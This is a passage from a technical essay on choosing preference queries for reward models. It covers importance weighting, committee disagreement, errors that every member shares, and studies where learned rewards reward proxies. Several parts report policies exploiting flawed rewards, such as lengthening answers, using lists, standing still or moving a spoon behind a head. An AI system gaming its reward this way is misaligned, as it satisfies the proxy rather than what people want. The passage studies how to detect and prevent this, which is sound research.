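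The method was especially good at finding rare cases. In a dataset of 43,500 examples from seven classes, the rarest class made up only 0.014% of the data. Random selection needed more than 8,000 queries to find at least one example of each class, and cluster-based sampling needed 880. But the saving depends on the clusters. When Dasgupta and Hsu clustered newsgroup posts by raw word counts, the clusters matched the topics poorly, and they had to represent the text differently. An engineer looking for flattery would likewise need a representation that places flattering answers close together. (Some query rules for language models include a diversity term for a similar reason.)

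### Weighting the labels

*Importance Weighted Active Learning* corrects the bias with weights instead of clusters. Pairs arrive one at a time, and the learner does the following with each:

1. Calculate a query probability p, which is never below a fixed floor p_min.
2. Request the label with probability p, and otherwise skip the pair.
3. Store each label with a weight of 1/p.
4. Fit the model by minimising the weighted sum of its losses.

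A pair queried with probability 0.1 gets a weight of 10, because the learner skips an average of nine such pairs for each one it queries. A pair queried with probability p gets a weight of 1/p, so its average contribution is p × 1/p = 1. The weighted loss of any hypothesis therefore equals, on average, the loss it would have if people had labelled every pair.

One version of the method calculates the query probability from a committee:

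p = p_min + (1 − p_min) × (largest difference in loss between two members)

The losses are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the members agree on a pair, p is equal to the floor, and if they disagree completely, p is 1. Suppose that the floor is 0.1, and that the members disagree completely on pairs with 200 to 300 extra words but agree on everything else, including flattery. For 1,000 pairs, the averages are:

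| Pairs | Number | p | Labels | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two large groups | 900 | 0.1 | 90 | 900 |
| Flattering | 50 | 0.1 | 5 | 50 |
| 200 to 300 words | 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 |

The floor ensures that people judge some flattering answers, but without weights the learner would still choose the worse cut-off, 250 words. That cut-off contradicts only the 5 labels on flattering pairs, while the 75-word cut-off contradicts 25 labels on pairs with 200 to 250 extra words. With weights, the contradictions add up to 50 for the 250-word cut-off and 25 for the 75-word one, so the learner chooses the better cut-off after 145 labels instead of 1,000.

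The paper proves a guarantee for any finite set H of hypotheses and any pattern of label noise. After T pairs, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted loss of every hypothesis is within

(√2 / p_min) · √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / T)

of its true loss. This margin shrinks to zero as T grows, so the learner converges on the best hypothesis in the set.

This weighting increases variance, which appears in the formula as 1/p_min. In the worst case, the learner needs 2/p_min² times as many labels as ordinary supervised learning, or 200 times as many when p_min is 0.1. The flattery example is much less extreme. The learner labels five flattering pairs on average, but there is an 11% chance that it labels two or fewer. Their total weight is then at most 20, and the learner still chooses the wrong cut-off. After 4,000 pairs, the chance of this mistake is below 1%.

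Another version of the method needs no floor. It keeps a set of surviving hypotheses and sets p to the largest difference in loss between any two of them. A pair with a small p gets a large weight, but the surviving hypotheses have similar losses on it, so no single label can change their ranking much. In a test on handwritten 3s and 5s, this version performed about as well as a learner that used every label, while requesting fewer than a third of them.

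*Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* presents an algorithm that doesn't need to keep a set of surviving hypotheses. For each pair, it finds the hypothesis with the lowest weighted error and the best hypothesis that makes the opposite prediction. The further apart their errors are, the less likely the algorithm is to request the label. The weighted labels also give unbiased error estimates for other kinds of model, which helps because engineers often reuse preference data to train new reward models.

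### When does the correction help?

The simple 1/p weights work when pairs arrive in a stream. With a fixed pool, the learner removes each pair after labelling it, which changes the probabilities for the rest. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, show that simple weights are then biased, and derive a corrected estimator called LURE. If the learner takes M labels from a pool of N pairs, the m-th label gets the weight

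1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

where q is the probability with which the learner picked that pair at that step. Under random selection, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. Suppose the learner takes 100 labels from 1,000 pairs. If its first pick was ten times less likely than under random selection, the label gets a weight of 9.1, and if it was ten times more likely, 0.19. Every remaining pair must have some chance of selection, so a rule that always takes the highest-scoring pair doesn't qualify. An engineer can fix this by choosing a random pair a small share of the time.

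Farquhar and colleagues found that the correction improved linear regression but slightly worsened a neural network with about 80,000 parameters that classified images. They explain this by two errors that partly cancel. A flexible network overfits, which makes its training loss too low, while active selection favours difficult examples, which makes that loss too high. Removing only the second error can therefore increase the total error. Linear regression hardly overfits, so there is little to cancel the bias from selection.

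Farquhar and colleagues advise correcting the bias when the model is unlikely to overfit or when the data are very unbalanced. Large reward models are more like the neural network than the straight-line model, so reweighting their training labels may not help, although the networks Farquhar and colleagues tested were only small image classifiers. A large reward model could also learn to treat flattery separately from length if it had a few labels on flattering answers. Including some of those answers in the queries would then matter more than how much weight each label gets.

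### Biased labellers and biased queries

Choosing queries can also amplify the errors of a simulated labeller. Suppose the labeller chooses the longer answer 10 percentage points too often on technical questions and 10 points too rarely on casual ones. In a random sample with equal numbers of both, the errors roughly cancel, and a reward model learns approximately the right weight for length. If a query rule picks technical questions 80% of the time, the labeller chooses the longer answer 6 points too often on average.

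*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 17 simulated labellers on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. The researchers combined 32 to 512 human labels with 256 to 1,024 simulated ones and varied how the learner chose pairs for the simulated labeller. They measured policy regret, the loss from following the learned reward instead of a reference reward fitted to separate human choices. Average regret, in thousandths, was 4.88 when the learner chose pairs at random and 13.42 when it chose them by entropy. The reward model started at 8.86, so the labels on pairs chosen by entropy made it worse.

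This was hardly visible in average accuracy. The reward models trained on entropy-selected pairs predicted 57.1% of held-out human choices, compared with 58.2% for those trained on randomly selected pairs.

Some active rules did reduce regret. D-optimal design reduced it to 2.45, and Du and colleagues reduced it further, to 1.99, by estimating the simulated labeller's deviations from people's preferences alongside the reward. Their rule favours pairs whose labels are still informative about people's preferences after accounting for those deviations. However, these rewards used only two features, so they had little room to overfit. Sampling bias is most harmful in such cases, by Farquhar and colleagues' reasoning, so larger reward models may be less affected.

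### Labels that the model can't learn from

A query rule can also concentrate on examples that the model cannot learn. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight active learning methods with five models on four datasets of questions about images. None of the methods consistently beat random selection, and some did worse.

To find out why, the researchers trained a model on the whole pool and recorded its confidence in the correct answer to each question during training. For 25% to 30% of the questions in one large dataset, confidence stayed low throughout. Many of these questions required the model to read text in the image or to know facts that the image didn't show. Others had several reasonable answers. The active methods chose many of these hard questions early and turned to easier ones only when the hard ones began to run out.

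Even BALD chose these outliers. Its formula assumes a learner that updates its beliefs correctly, but if a network can't represent the skill that a question requires, its predictions may keep varying however many labels it gets. Something similar could happen with preferences if people compare two proofs by checking each step and the reward model can't do this. Committee members would guess differently, so the learner would request more labels on proofs, but these wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

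When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half of the pool, mostly outliers, active learning needed a third to a half as many labels as random selection. Removing 25% or 10% of the pool helped less. This experiment supports their explanation but doesn't give engineers a remedy, because finding the outliers required labels for the whole pool. Which questions are outliers also depends on the model, and a more capable model may learn from questions that these five models could not.

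Difficult examples aren't always useless, either. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selected hard pairs from four preference datasets. Reward models trained on these pairs often did about as well as those trained on all the data on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. But the pairs were already labeled, and labels can help distinguish a difficult pair from a hopeless one. A learner choosing its next query doesn't have the label yet.

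### Can the chosen labels also serve as a test set?

Engineers may also want to use the labels to measure accuracy, but the result can be badly wrong if they don't correct for how the pairs were chosen. In the original pool of 1,000 pairs, "reward length" predicts 95% of people's choices. If an engineer labels 50 common pairs and all 50 separating pairs, "reward length" gets every common pair right and every separating pair wrong, so its measured accuracy is 50%. The pool has 950 common pairs, so counting each common label 19 times and each separating label once brings the estimate back to 95%.

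Farquhar and colleagues recommend the correction more strongly for testing than for training, because the model is already fixed and there is no overfitting to cancel. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, applied LURE to language models that classified text. They used a second, often smaller model to predict the labels and favoured inputs on which its predictions differed from those of the model under test. This typically reduced the error in the estimated loss by 32% compared with random test sets of the same size. It did badly in one case, which they traced to many incorrect labels in the dataset. A wrong label on an apparently easy input can be especially harmful, because the input gets both a large loss and a large weight.

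Large weights were a bigger problem when models wrote out their answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that two versions of LURE did no better than random testing on four benchmarks. If the smaller model was confident about a question that was hard for the larger one, the question was unlikely to be selected, but if it was, its weight could dominate the estimate. Liu and colleagues instead sorted questions into five groups by how much the smaller model's answers varied in meaning. They drew random questions within each group, took relatively more from the uncertain groups, and weighted each group's average by its share of the pool. The resulting estimate was unbiased and needed on average 22.9% fewer labels than random testing for the same precision.

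A separate test set avoids the problem. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which uses active learning to build preference datasets, trains a new reward model on the selected pairs and tests it on an outside benchmark, RewardBench 2. To measure accuracy on a particular pool, an engineer can set aside a random sample of it before choosing any queries. "Reward length" would still score about 95% on such a sample, so the engineer should also report accuracy separately for common and separating pairs.

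## What if no committee member holds the intended reward?

Choosing queries by disagreement can fail before anyone labels a pair if every committee member has learned the same proxy. Suppose all five members have learned "reward length". On the 50 separating pairs, each member gives the longer, less accurate answer a 95% chance of winning, although people would choose the other answer 95% of the time. Because the members' predictions are identical, vote entropy, variance and mutual information are all zero, and disagreement gives no reason to query these pairs. If the members disagree about something else, such as how much bullet points matter, the learner uses its labels on that instead. It then does worse than random selection, which picks a separating pair one time in twenty.

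A larger committee solves this only if its members learn independently. If each network had a 90% chance of learning length and a 10% chance of learning accuracy, all five members would learn length 59% of the time, but a committee of 100 would almost never do so. But the members may all start from one pretrained model, a network that has already learned to predict text. If that model determines which feature they learn, they will all learn length 90% of the time, however large the committee is.

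### What do committee members share?

Engineers can make the members differ in several ways, but each leaves something in common:

| Source of variety | What the members still share |
|---|---|
| Random seeds for fine-tuning | One pretrained model and the same labels |
| Bootstrap samples of the labels | One pretrained model and the same gaps in the labels |
| Several heads on one frozen backbone | Every feature they can use |
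| Dropout or a Laplace approximation | One trained network |
| Random seeds for pretraining | The same architecture, similar text and the same labels |
| Different families of pretrained model | The same labels and often similar text |

When members are trained on bootstrap samples, they can disagree about a kind of pair that appears in some resamples of the labels but not in others. But if none of the labels comes from a separating pair, no resample contains one. In the length example, there is a 36% chance that 20 random labels include no separating pair.

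It takes less compute to keep one pretrained model, the backbone, frozen and train several small networks, or heads, on top of it. *ActiveUltraFeedback* does this, giving every head the same list of numbers that the backbone computes from the prompt and answer. It uses the standard deviation of the heads' rewards to measure epistemic uncertainty. The networks are so small that *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses an ensemble of 100. But if the backbone's numbers don't reflect whether an answer is accurate, no head can reward accuracy.

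Dropout and the Laplace approximation both approximate a Bayesian distribution over networks. Dropout switches off random parts of one trained network each time it makes a prediction, while the Laplace approximation samples from a bell curve around the network's weights. Both produce variations on a single trained network, so if that network learned a proxy, all the committee members may share it.

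### Do reward models disagree where they are wrong?

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) built committees from one pretrained language model with 417 million parameters. Each member started as a copy of that model with a new final layer of random weights, and training then adjusted the whole network. The labels were people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. In each member's training data, every label counted either twice or not at all, with equal probability. For each query, the learner drew 16 random pairs of summaries and requested a label for the pair on which the members' predictions varied most.

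With 4,096 labels, this was not significantly more accurate than random selection. Two other active rules did no better. The rules might have been poor, or all the pairs might have been about equally informative. To test the disagreement directly, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full dataset and used it as a simulated labeller, so they knew the exact probability of every choice. They compared the committee's disagreement on each pair with the committee's actual error. The rank correlation was about 0.25 for three members and only 0.36 for 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error.

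The committee's average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated, meaning that choices it rated 70% likely occurred about 70% of the time. The length example shows how a committee can be well calibrated and still rely on a proxy. A committee that used only length, trained on labels for randomly chosen pairs, would give the longer answer a 90.5% chance of being chosen in every pair. That is correct on average, but people choose the longer answer in 95% of the common pairs and only 5% of the separating ones.

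Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model, which greatly reduces the number of labels needed. The experiment didn't test committees built from several pretrained models, so it couldn't confirm this explanation. It also covered only summarisation, where random selection may be hard to beat.

### Larger committees at lower cost

Because the correlation rose with committee size, Gleave and Irving suggest that thousands of members might be enough. Training thousands of separate networks would take a great deal of computation. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes a way to sample any number of members after training only one network.

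The usual obstacle is the size of the distribution. A bell curve over a network's weights needs a covariance for every pair of weights, or 25 million entries for a network with 5,000 weights. Zhou and Biyik let the weights vary in only 200 directions, which requires 40,000 entries. Their method, PreferenceEKF, works as follows:

1. Train the network briefly on a few labels and record how its weights change.
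2. Find the 200 directions that best describe those changes, and start with a bell curve over positions along them.
3. Sample positions from the bell curve and convert each into a full set of weights, which gives a committee.
4. Query the pair with the highest mutual information.
5. Update the bell curve with an extended Kalman filter, which approximates the Bradley-Terry formula by a straight line near the current estimate.

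PreferenceEKF updates using only the latest answer, whereas the alternatives retrain on every answer so far. Across 12 simulated control tasks with 60 queries each, it ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks and over 40 times as fast as a method that samples only the last layer's weights. It also predicted a simulated labeller's choices at least as well as both of these methods, and as well as or better than dropout and the Laplace approximation. PreferenceEKF drew 100 members, but it still did best when every method used five, so committee size alone doesn't explain the result. The policies trained on the resulting rewards performed about equally well whichever active method had produced them.

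Sampling more members doesn't necessarily add the missing hypothesis. In the example with weights a for accuracy and b for length, one stretched bell curve could cover everything from a = 3, b = 0 to a = 0, b = 3. But in a neural network, the samples can reach "reward accuracy" only if some combination of the 200 directions leads there. If the first training run learned only length, there may be no such combination. Zhou and Biyik found that random directions also worked well once there were enough of them, which would make the method less dependent on that run. They tested small networks and say it is unclear whether the method would work for reward models the size of large language models.

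### Errors that every member makes

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, varied the pretraining that Gleave and Irving had kept fixed. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of text. They fine-tuned each model five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out labels. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 summaries, they gave the highest score to different ones more than half the time. Models from the same run agreed more often, which supports Gleave and Irving's explanation.

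Committees chose better answers when their members came from different pretraining runs. Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of many candidate summaries, and a larger reward model compared the winners with the starting policy's summaries. Averaging the scores of five members from different pretraining runs gave a win rate of 90%. Five members from the same run reached 87.3%, and a single reward model averaged 85.3%. The larger model was trained on the same labels as the committees, so it may have missed some of their errors.

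Even in the more varied committees, members shared proxies. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy on the average reward of five members from different pretraining runs, its summaries roughly doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the human data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. On a dialogue task, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Policies trained on individual members changed in similar ways. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that committees can estimate uncertainty well on close decisions but underestimate it far from the training data, and the policy moves its answers into regions where every member extrapolates in the same wrong way. They warn that dropout and some other uncertainty methods may have the same weakness. They didn't use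 the committees to choose queries, but choosing by the members' disagreement would probably have produced few queries about lists.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the problem in two formulas. Suppose each member's error on an answer is the sum of a shared part c and an individual part u, all independent of each other and zero on average. For J members whose scores are on the same scale,

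variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1) / J) · Var(u)

Averaging the members' scores reduces their individual errors but not the error they share, which doesn't appear in their disagreement either. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation using only the members' scores can recover the shared error. If we raise the true quality of long answers by some amount and lower every member's error on them by the same amount, the scores don't change. So we can't tell from the scores whether a committee values long answers correctly or overrates them.

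Afrin and Shihab also calculate how many independent judges a committee is equivalent to. If the errors of any two of its J members have correlation ρ, the effective number is J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ). In an audit of reward models from three families, a panel of four was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges. This implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of members would be equivalent to only 1.8. The true effective number may be higher, because they measured errors against another model's scores, and that model's own errors can't be distinguished from errors shared by the whole panel.

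Human labels can reveal an error that the whole committee shares, but only if people label pairs on which the committee agrees. An engineer could reserve some of the labeling budget for random pairs and review those where the human label contradicts every member's prediction. In the length example, if every member had learned only length, about 19 of 200 random labels would contradict the committee. About half of those would come from the ten or so separating pairs, where the chosen answer is shorter but more accurate.

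Mixing families of pretrained models is another way to turn a shared error into a disagreement. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. The models scored one-word answers to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about achievement and ability relatively high, while Gemma-based models favoured words about love and relationships. The difference also appeared when Christian and colleagues trained models from both families on identical preference data. It took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to remove most of it, but that didn't close the gap with a third family, Qwen.

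A committee built only on Gemma might therefore never choose a query that tests its preference for "love" over "freedom", while a Llama-based member could expose it. Active learning is meant for budgets far below 100,000 labels, where these inherited differences are large. But the evidence comes from very short answers, and Afrin and Shihab's panel of four also mixed model families, yet fell far short of four independent judges.

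### Training heads to disagree

The members of all these committees differ by chance or because they were pretrained differently. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) instead trains the members to rely on different features. In the paper's example, a classifier learns from photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. It could fit every label by recognising either the animal or the background, and one photograph of a cow in a desert would show which it had learned.

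Their method, DivDis, needs labelled training data and a separate set of unlabelled target data in which the features come apart. It trains one network with several heads to minimise

Σ (error of head i on the labelled data) + λ₁ Σ I(head i, head j) + λ₂ Σ D(head i)

The first sum makes every head fit the labels. The second runs over pairs of heads and measures the mutual information between their predictions on the target data, which is zero when the predictions are statistically independent. The third is optional and penalises a head if the proportions of labels it predicts differ from those the engineer expects, so that it can't give every target example the same label. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the last two terms.

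Making the heads' predictions independent works better than making them opposite. Suppose length and accuracy are unrelated in a set of unlabelled pairs, and each is as likely to favour answer A as answer B. If both heads prefer the longer answer, each head's prediction determines the other's, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit. If one head prefers the longer answer and the other the shorter, they disagree on every pair, but the mutual information is still 1 bit because both rely on length. If one head follows length and the other accuracy, the mutual information is zero.

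The choice of unlabelled data therefore matters. In the original pool of 1,000 pairs, accuracy and length agree 95% of the time, so a head that followed accuracy and a head that followed length would have a mutual information of 0.71 bits. The training loss would keep pushing those heads apart, which could move them away from the intended reward. An engineer would do better with a set of pairs in which the longer answer is more accurate only about half the time.

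In the second stage, DivDis ranks the target examples by the total difference between the heads' predictions,

Σ |f_i(x) − f_j(x)|

where the sum runs over all pairs of heads. People label the few examples at the top of the ranking, and the engineer keeps the head that gets the most of them right. Lee and colleagues also consider labelling random examples. To pick the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, it is then enough to have

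2(ln 2N + ln(1/δ)) / Δ² labels,

where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the second best. With a gap of 50 percentage points and a 95% chance of success, two heads need at most 36 random labels and 20 heads need at most 54. Extra heads cost few labels because the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of N.

### How well did the heads find different features?

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. They removed every training image in which the bird and the background conflicted, so the background alone predicted every label. They then measured accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background each method handled worst. All the methods below used two heads or two networks:

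| Method | Accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, with labels to choose a member | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

The second row shows the problem with relying on chance to make the networks differ. Labels from the target data hardly helped the ordinary ensemble, presumably because both networks had learned the background, so neither was a good choice.

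On this dataset and one of celebrity faces, DivDis did better with 4 target labels than two other methods with 128. One added the labelled examples to ordinary training, and the other refitted only the last layer of a trained network. DivDis also had the unlabelled target images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing queries. Even with randomly chosen labels, DivDis needed far fewer labels than the other two methods, which suggests that much of the reduction came from training the heads to differ. In another test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck. One actively chosen label was enough to pick the better head, while random selection worked with 32 labels.

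The gains were smaller for a proxy that arose naturally. In chest X-rays, a classifier can identify a collapsed lung from the drain that doctors insert to treat it. An ordinary classifier ranked a patient with the condition but no drain above a patient without the condition 71.7% of the time, and DivDis raised this to 73.7%. On the original version of the celebrity dataset, where some training labels contradict the proxy, DivDis reached only 55.0% on the worst group. The best competing method reached 81.1%, though only when its settings had been tuned with labels that identified the groups.

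DivDis can also miss a feature. Lee and colleagues combined four small images into one and made all four predict the label during training. With four heads, the best head for the hardest image reached 53.4% accuracy. Guessing gives 50%, and training directly on that image gives 68.7%. With two heads, accuracy was lower on all four images. An engineer who doesn't know how many proxies there are can't be sure of choosing enough heads.

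All these tests involved classification, not rewards. The same loss could apply to predicted choices between answers, but it would encourage heads to favour different answers, whereas partial reliance on length may change only the size of the reward gap and leave the favoured answer the same. People's choices are also noisier than the labels in these datasets, so picking a head would take more choices than labels.

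### When the true reward is outside the model class

Sometimes the models can't represent the intended reward, so no way of training the members can help. Suppose people prefer whichever answer is closer to 200 words, but the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed number of points per word. If half of the pairs contain two answers below 200 words and half contain two above, people choose the longer answer in half of the pairs and the shorter in the other half. The best weight on length is zero. As labels accumulate, every member approaches that weight and predicts an even split on every pair. The members then no longer disagree, and people's consistent preferences look like aleatoric uncertainty.

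Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, found a similar limit in simulations of devices that assist human movement. Simulated users compared the physical outcomes of different control settings, and their rewards were curved functions of eight outcomes. With the same query rule, a linear reward model stopped improving while its error in predicting preferences was still above 10%, but a Gaussian process model kept improving. The simulated rewards came from Gaussian processes, which favoured the Gaussian process model. However, that model also reached errors of 6.4% to 7.7% after 1,000 queries when the users' rewards came from three other families of functions.

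Leaving out an outcome that users cared about increased the error sharply, while including irrelevant outcomes increased it only modestly. Park and Collins therefore recommend keeping any feature that could plausibly matter. A language reward model has a similar problem if its frozen backbone doesn't represent accuracy. An engineer who suspects this could train the backbone along with the heads, which gives the backbone a chance to learn that feature.

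A more flexible model also has more ways to be wrong where it has little data. With eight outcomes, reaching a 10% error took 958 queries with random selection and 563 when queries were chosen by mutual information. With the largest number of outcomes tested, mutual information needed more queries than random selection. Park and Collins suggest that it favored remote regions where the hypotheses extrapolated differently. Their own rule chose queries by how much each would reduce uncertainty across many undecided comparisons. It needed 413 queries with eight outcomes and kept its advantage as the number of outcomes grew.

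## Has targeted questioning separated intended features from proxies?

Most experiments on choosing queries measure average accuracy or task performance, and neither reliably reveals a proxy. A few directly test whether the queries separate intended features from proxies, using tasks where the researchers know which features matter and which are only correlated with them. In these tests, ordinary active selection has done little better than random selection. Methods that add outside knowledge about the features or construct new queries have done better, though mostly with simulated people.

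### Accurate reward models with the wrong reward

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of the problem. It used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoon of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The researchers generated varied movements by making an expert policy act at random some of the time. They then labelled every pair of movements in sets of 40, 120 and 324 according to the true reward, which gave 780, 7,140 and 52,326 labels.

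With the largest set, the reward models predicted almost all the choices in a separate test set of 1,770 pairs, but the policies trained on them did badly:

| Task | Test accuracy | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor policy training can't explain these results, because the reward models gave the bad policies higher scores than the good ones. In Feeding, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 under that reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 124. Under the true reward, the first policy scored −27 and the second scored 129.

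In Feeding, let d be the spoon's position relative to the mouth, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. The intended reward falls with distance from the mouth, so it includes −|d|, but the reward model mistakenly learned to reward d itself. The two are equal in front of the face, so comparing movements there cannot distinguish them. Few movements in the data went behind the head, but the trained policy moved the spoon there because the learned reward kept rising.

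Adding more labels of the same kind raised the success rate in Feeding from 6% with the smallest set to 60% with the largest, but the rate never exceeded 10% in Reacher or 2% in Itch Scratching. The 52,326 labels covered only 324 movements, so most of the extra labels compared the same movements in new pairs.

Removing inputs that didn't affect the true reward, such as the arm's speed of rotation, greatly improved performance on Reacher. It didn't help in Feeding, where the proxy came from the spoon's position, which did affect the true reward. Label noise led to worse policies without lowering the reward models' test accuracy. In one test, labels from a simulated labeller that followed the Bradley-Terry formula produced reward models at least as accurate as those trained on error-free labels, but far worse policies.

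Showing the labeller new behaviour didn't solve the problem either. In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues drew ten movements from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with all the original movements, and trained the reward model and policy further. They repeated this 50 times, adding at least 445 labels each time. The final test error was very low, but the policies still performed poorly. The new movements presumably included the behaviour that the reward model wrongly rewarded. But the researchers kept adjusting the same reward model instead of training a new one, so its original errors may have persisted. They also labelled every new pair, so the test doesn't show what choosing queries well would have achieved.

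### Ranking behaviours instead of comparing pairs

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) compared several ways of choosing queries on tasks with built-in proxies. Their benchmark, Confusing Minigrid, has six tasks in which an agent moves around a small grid. In three of them (Empty, Dynamic Obstacles and Lava), the agent must reach a goal while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. Agents that head straight for the goal stop only when they get there, so still water predicts success. A policy trained on this proxy can earn its reward by standing still anywhere.

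In the other three tasks, the proxy is a position or a colour, and it holds in 90% of the training environments. For example, the key that the agent must fetch is usually yellow in training but can be any colour in testing.

Chen and colleagues' own method builds a ranking of behaviours, which they call a preference chain. It works as follows:

1. Train a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights, on labels for random pairs.
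2. Choose the behaviour whose place in the ranking would provide the most information about those weights.
3. Predict its place, and ask for comparisons with the behaviours near the two ends of the predicted range. Keep comparing until its place is clear.
4. Insert it there, or group it with a behaviour that the labeller considers equally good.
5. Work out its label against every other behaviour in the ranking, add these labels to the training data and retrain.

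The last step produces more labels than it uses comparisons. Adding a behaviour to a ranking of 29 by binary search takes about five comparisons but produces 29 labels, one for each behaviour already ranked. A full ranking of 30 behaviours, the maximum in these tests, implies an answer for all 435 pairs.

The chain method competed against random pairs, ordinary information gain and volume removal. All four had the same number of queries, 300 on the easier tasks and 600 on Lava-Position and Go to Door. The chain method used half to two-thirds of its queries on random pairs and the rest on ranking. The table gives the average true return of the trained policies over five runs:

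| Task | Random pairs | Information gain | Volume removal | Preference chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 12.90 | 7.33 | 14.66 | 18.13 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 7.17 | 5.34 | 4.06 | 11.78 |
| Lava | 8.70 | 13.33 | 9.75 | 17.65 |
| Lava-Position | 3.51 | 3.60 | 4.66 | 7.21 |
| Fetch | 10.60 | 9.93 | 10.80 | 11.52 |
| Go to Door | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.68 | 1.67 |

On Lava, information gain seems to recover about half of the difference between random pairs and the chain method, but results varied so much between runs that this could easily be chance (the standard deviation was 12.83 for random pairs and 8.35 for information gain). On four of the six tasks, information gain had a lower average than random pairs.

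Neither of the ordinary active methods did significantly better than random selection on any task. Their p-values ranged from 0.20 to 0.82, where values below 0.05 usually count as significant. The evidence for the chain method is stronger but still limited. Its p-value was 0.01 on Lava-Position, between 0.08 and 0.10 on the three tasks with the glass of water, and above 0.25 on the other two.

The averages mostly reflect how many runs learned the proxy. In a larger test by Chen and colleagues, with 25 runs per method, the chain method failed this way in 2 runs, while random pairs and ordinary information gain each failed in 6. A version that ranked randomly chosen behaviours failed in 4, and one that ranked well-chosen behaviours but didn't infer extra labels failed in 3. These counts are too small to tell the versions apart, but information gain showed no benefit in them without the ranking.

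Ranking may help because it compares one revealing behaviour with many others. Suppose an agent stops far from the goal, so the water is still but the agent has failed. Comparing this run with a successful one, in which the water is also still, shows that still water isn't enough for success. Once the failed run is ranked, the learner has the same comparison with every successful run in the ranking.

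Chen and colleagues also gave the random baseline more data. Some runs still failed with 900 labels, and the baseline's results became as consistent as the chain method's only with 1,500. The chain method used 300 human answers, 150 to label its initial pairs and 150 for ranking, so it needed about a fifth as many. Chen and colleagues describe the baseline as using ten times the data because they count only the initial pairs.

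This saving depends on reliable answers, and the tests included little noise. If 10% of answers are wrong, the five comparisons that place a behaviour are all correct only 59% of the time, and one misplaced behaviour can add many wrong labels. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be sensitive to noise.

### Finding the features that teaching neglected

Information gain is of little use for choosing queries if earlier data have already led the learner to assign high probability to a proxy. A group at MIT avoids this problem by identifying which features a person neglected when teaching a robot.

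*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) looks at how much each feature varies between demonstrations. Someone who shows a robot arm how to carry coffee might keep the cup upright every time but pass the laptop at very different distances. The consistent tilt and varying distance suggest that the person was controlling the tilt but not the distance.

To decide what counts as large, the researchers simulate demonstrators who do and don't attend to each feature. They then calculate which combination of neglected features best explains the observed variation. Four features give 16 combinations. A language model first removes features that shouldn't matter, such as the distance to an apple.

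Variation in the demonstrations can't show whether the person forgot about the laptop or doesn't care about it, so the robot names the feature, says it is unsure how to handle it, and asks for new demonstrations. When the robot fits the reward, the old demonstrations count mainly towards the features the person was already controlling, and the new ones towards the feature the robot named.

In simulation, asking about the diagnosed feature recovered the reward faster than asking about randomly chosen features. In a study with a real robot arm, 12 people gave new demonstrations after hearing the explanation, after watching the robot's current behaviour, or with no guidance. The score was the average true reward of the movements that the learned reward rated highest, divided by the range of true reward across all test movements. It rose by 0.021 after people heard the explanation, but fell by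 0.016 after they watched the robot and by 0.018 with no guidance.

Most of this benefit depended on how the robot used the demonstrations. When every demonstration counted equally towards every feature, the score fell by 0.017 even with the explanation. When the researchers applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. Knowing what people were attending to therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as getting better demonstrations.

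### Resetting beliefs before asking

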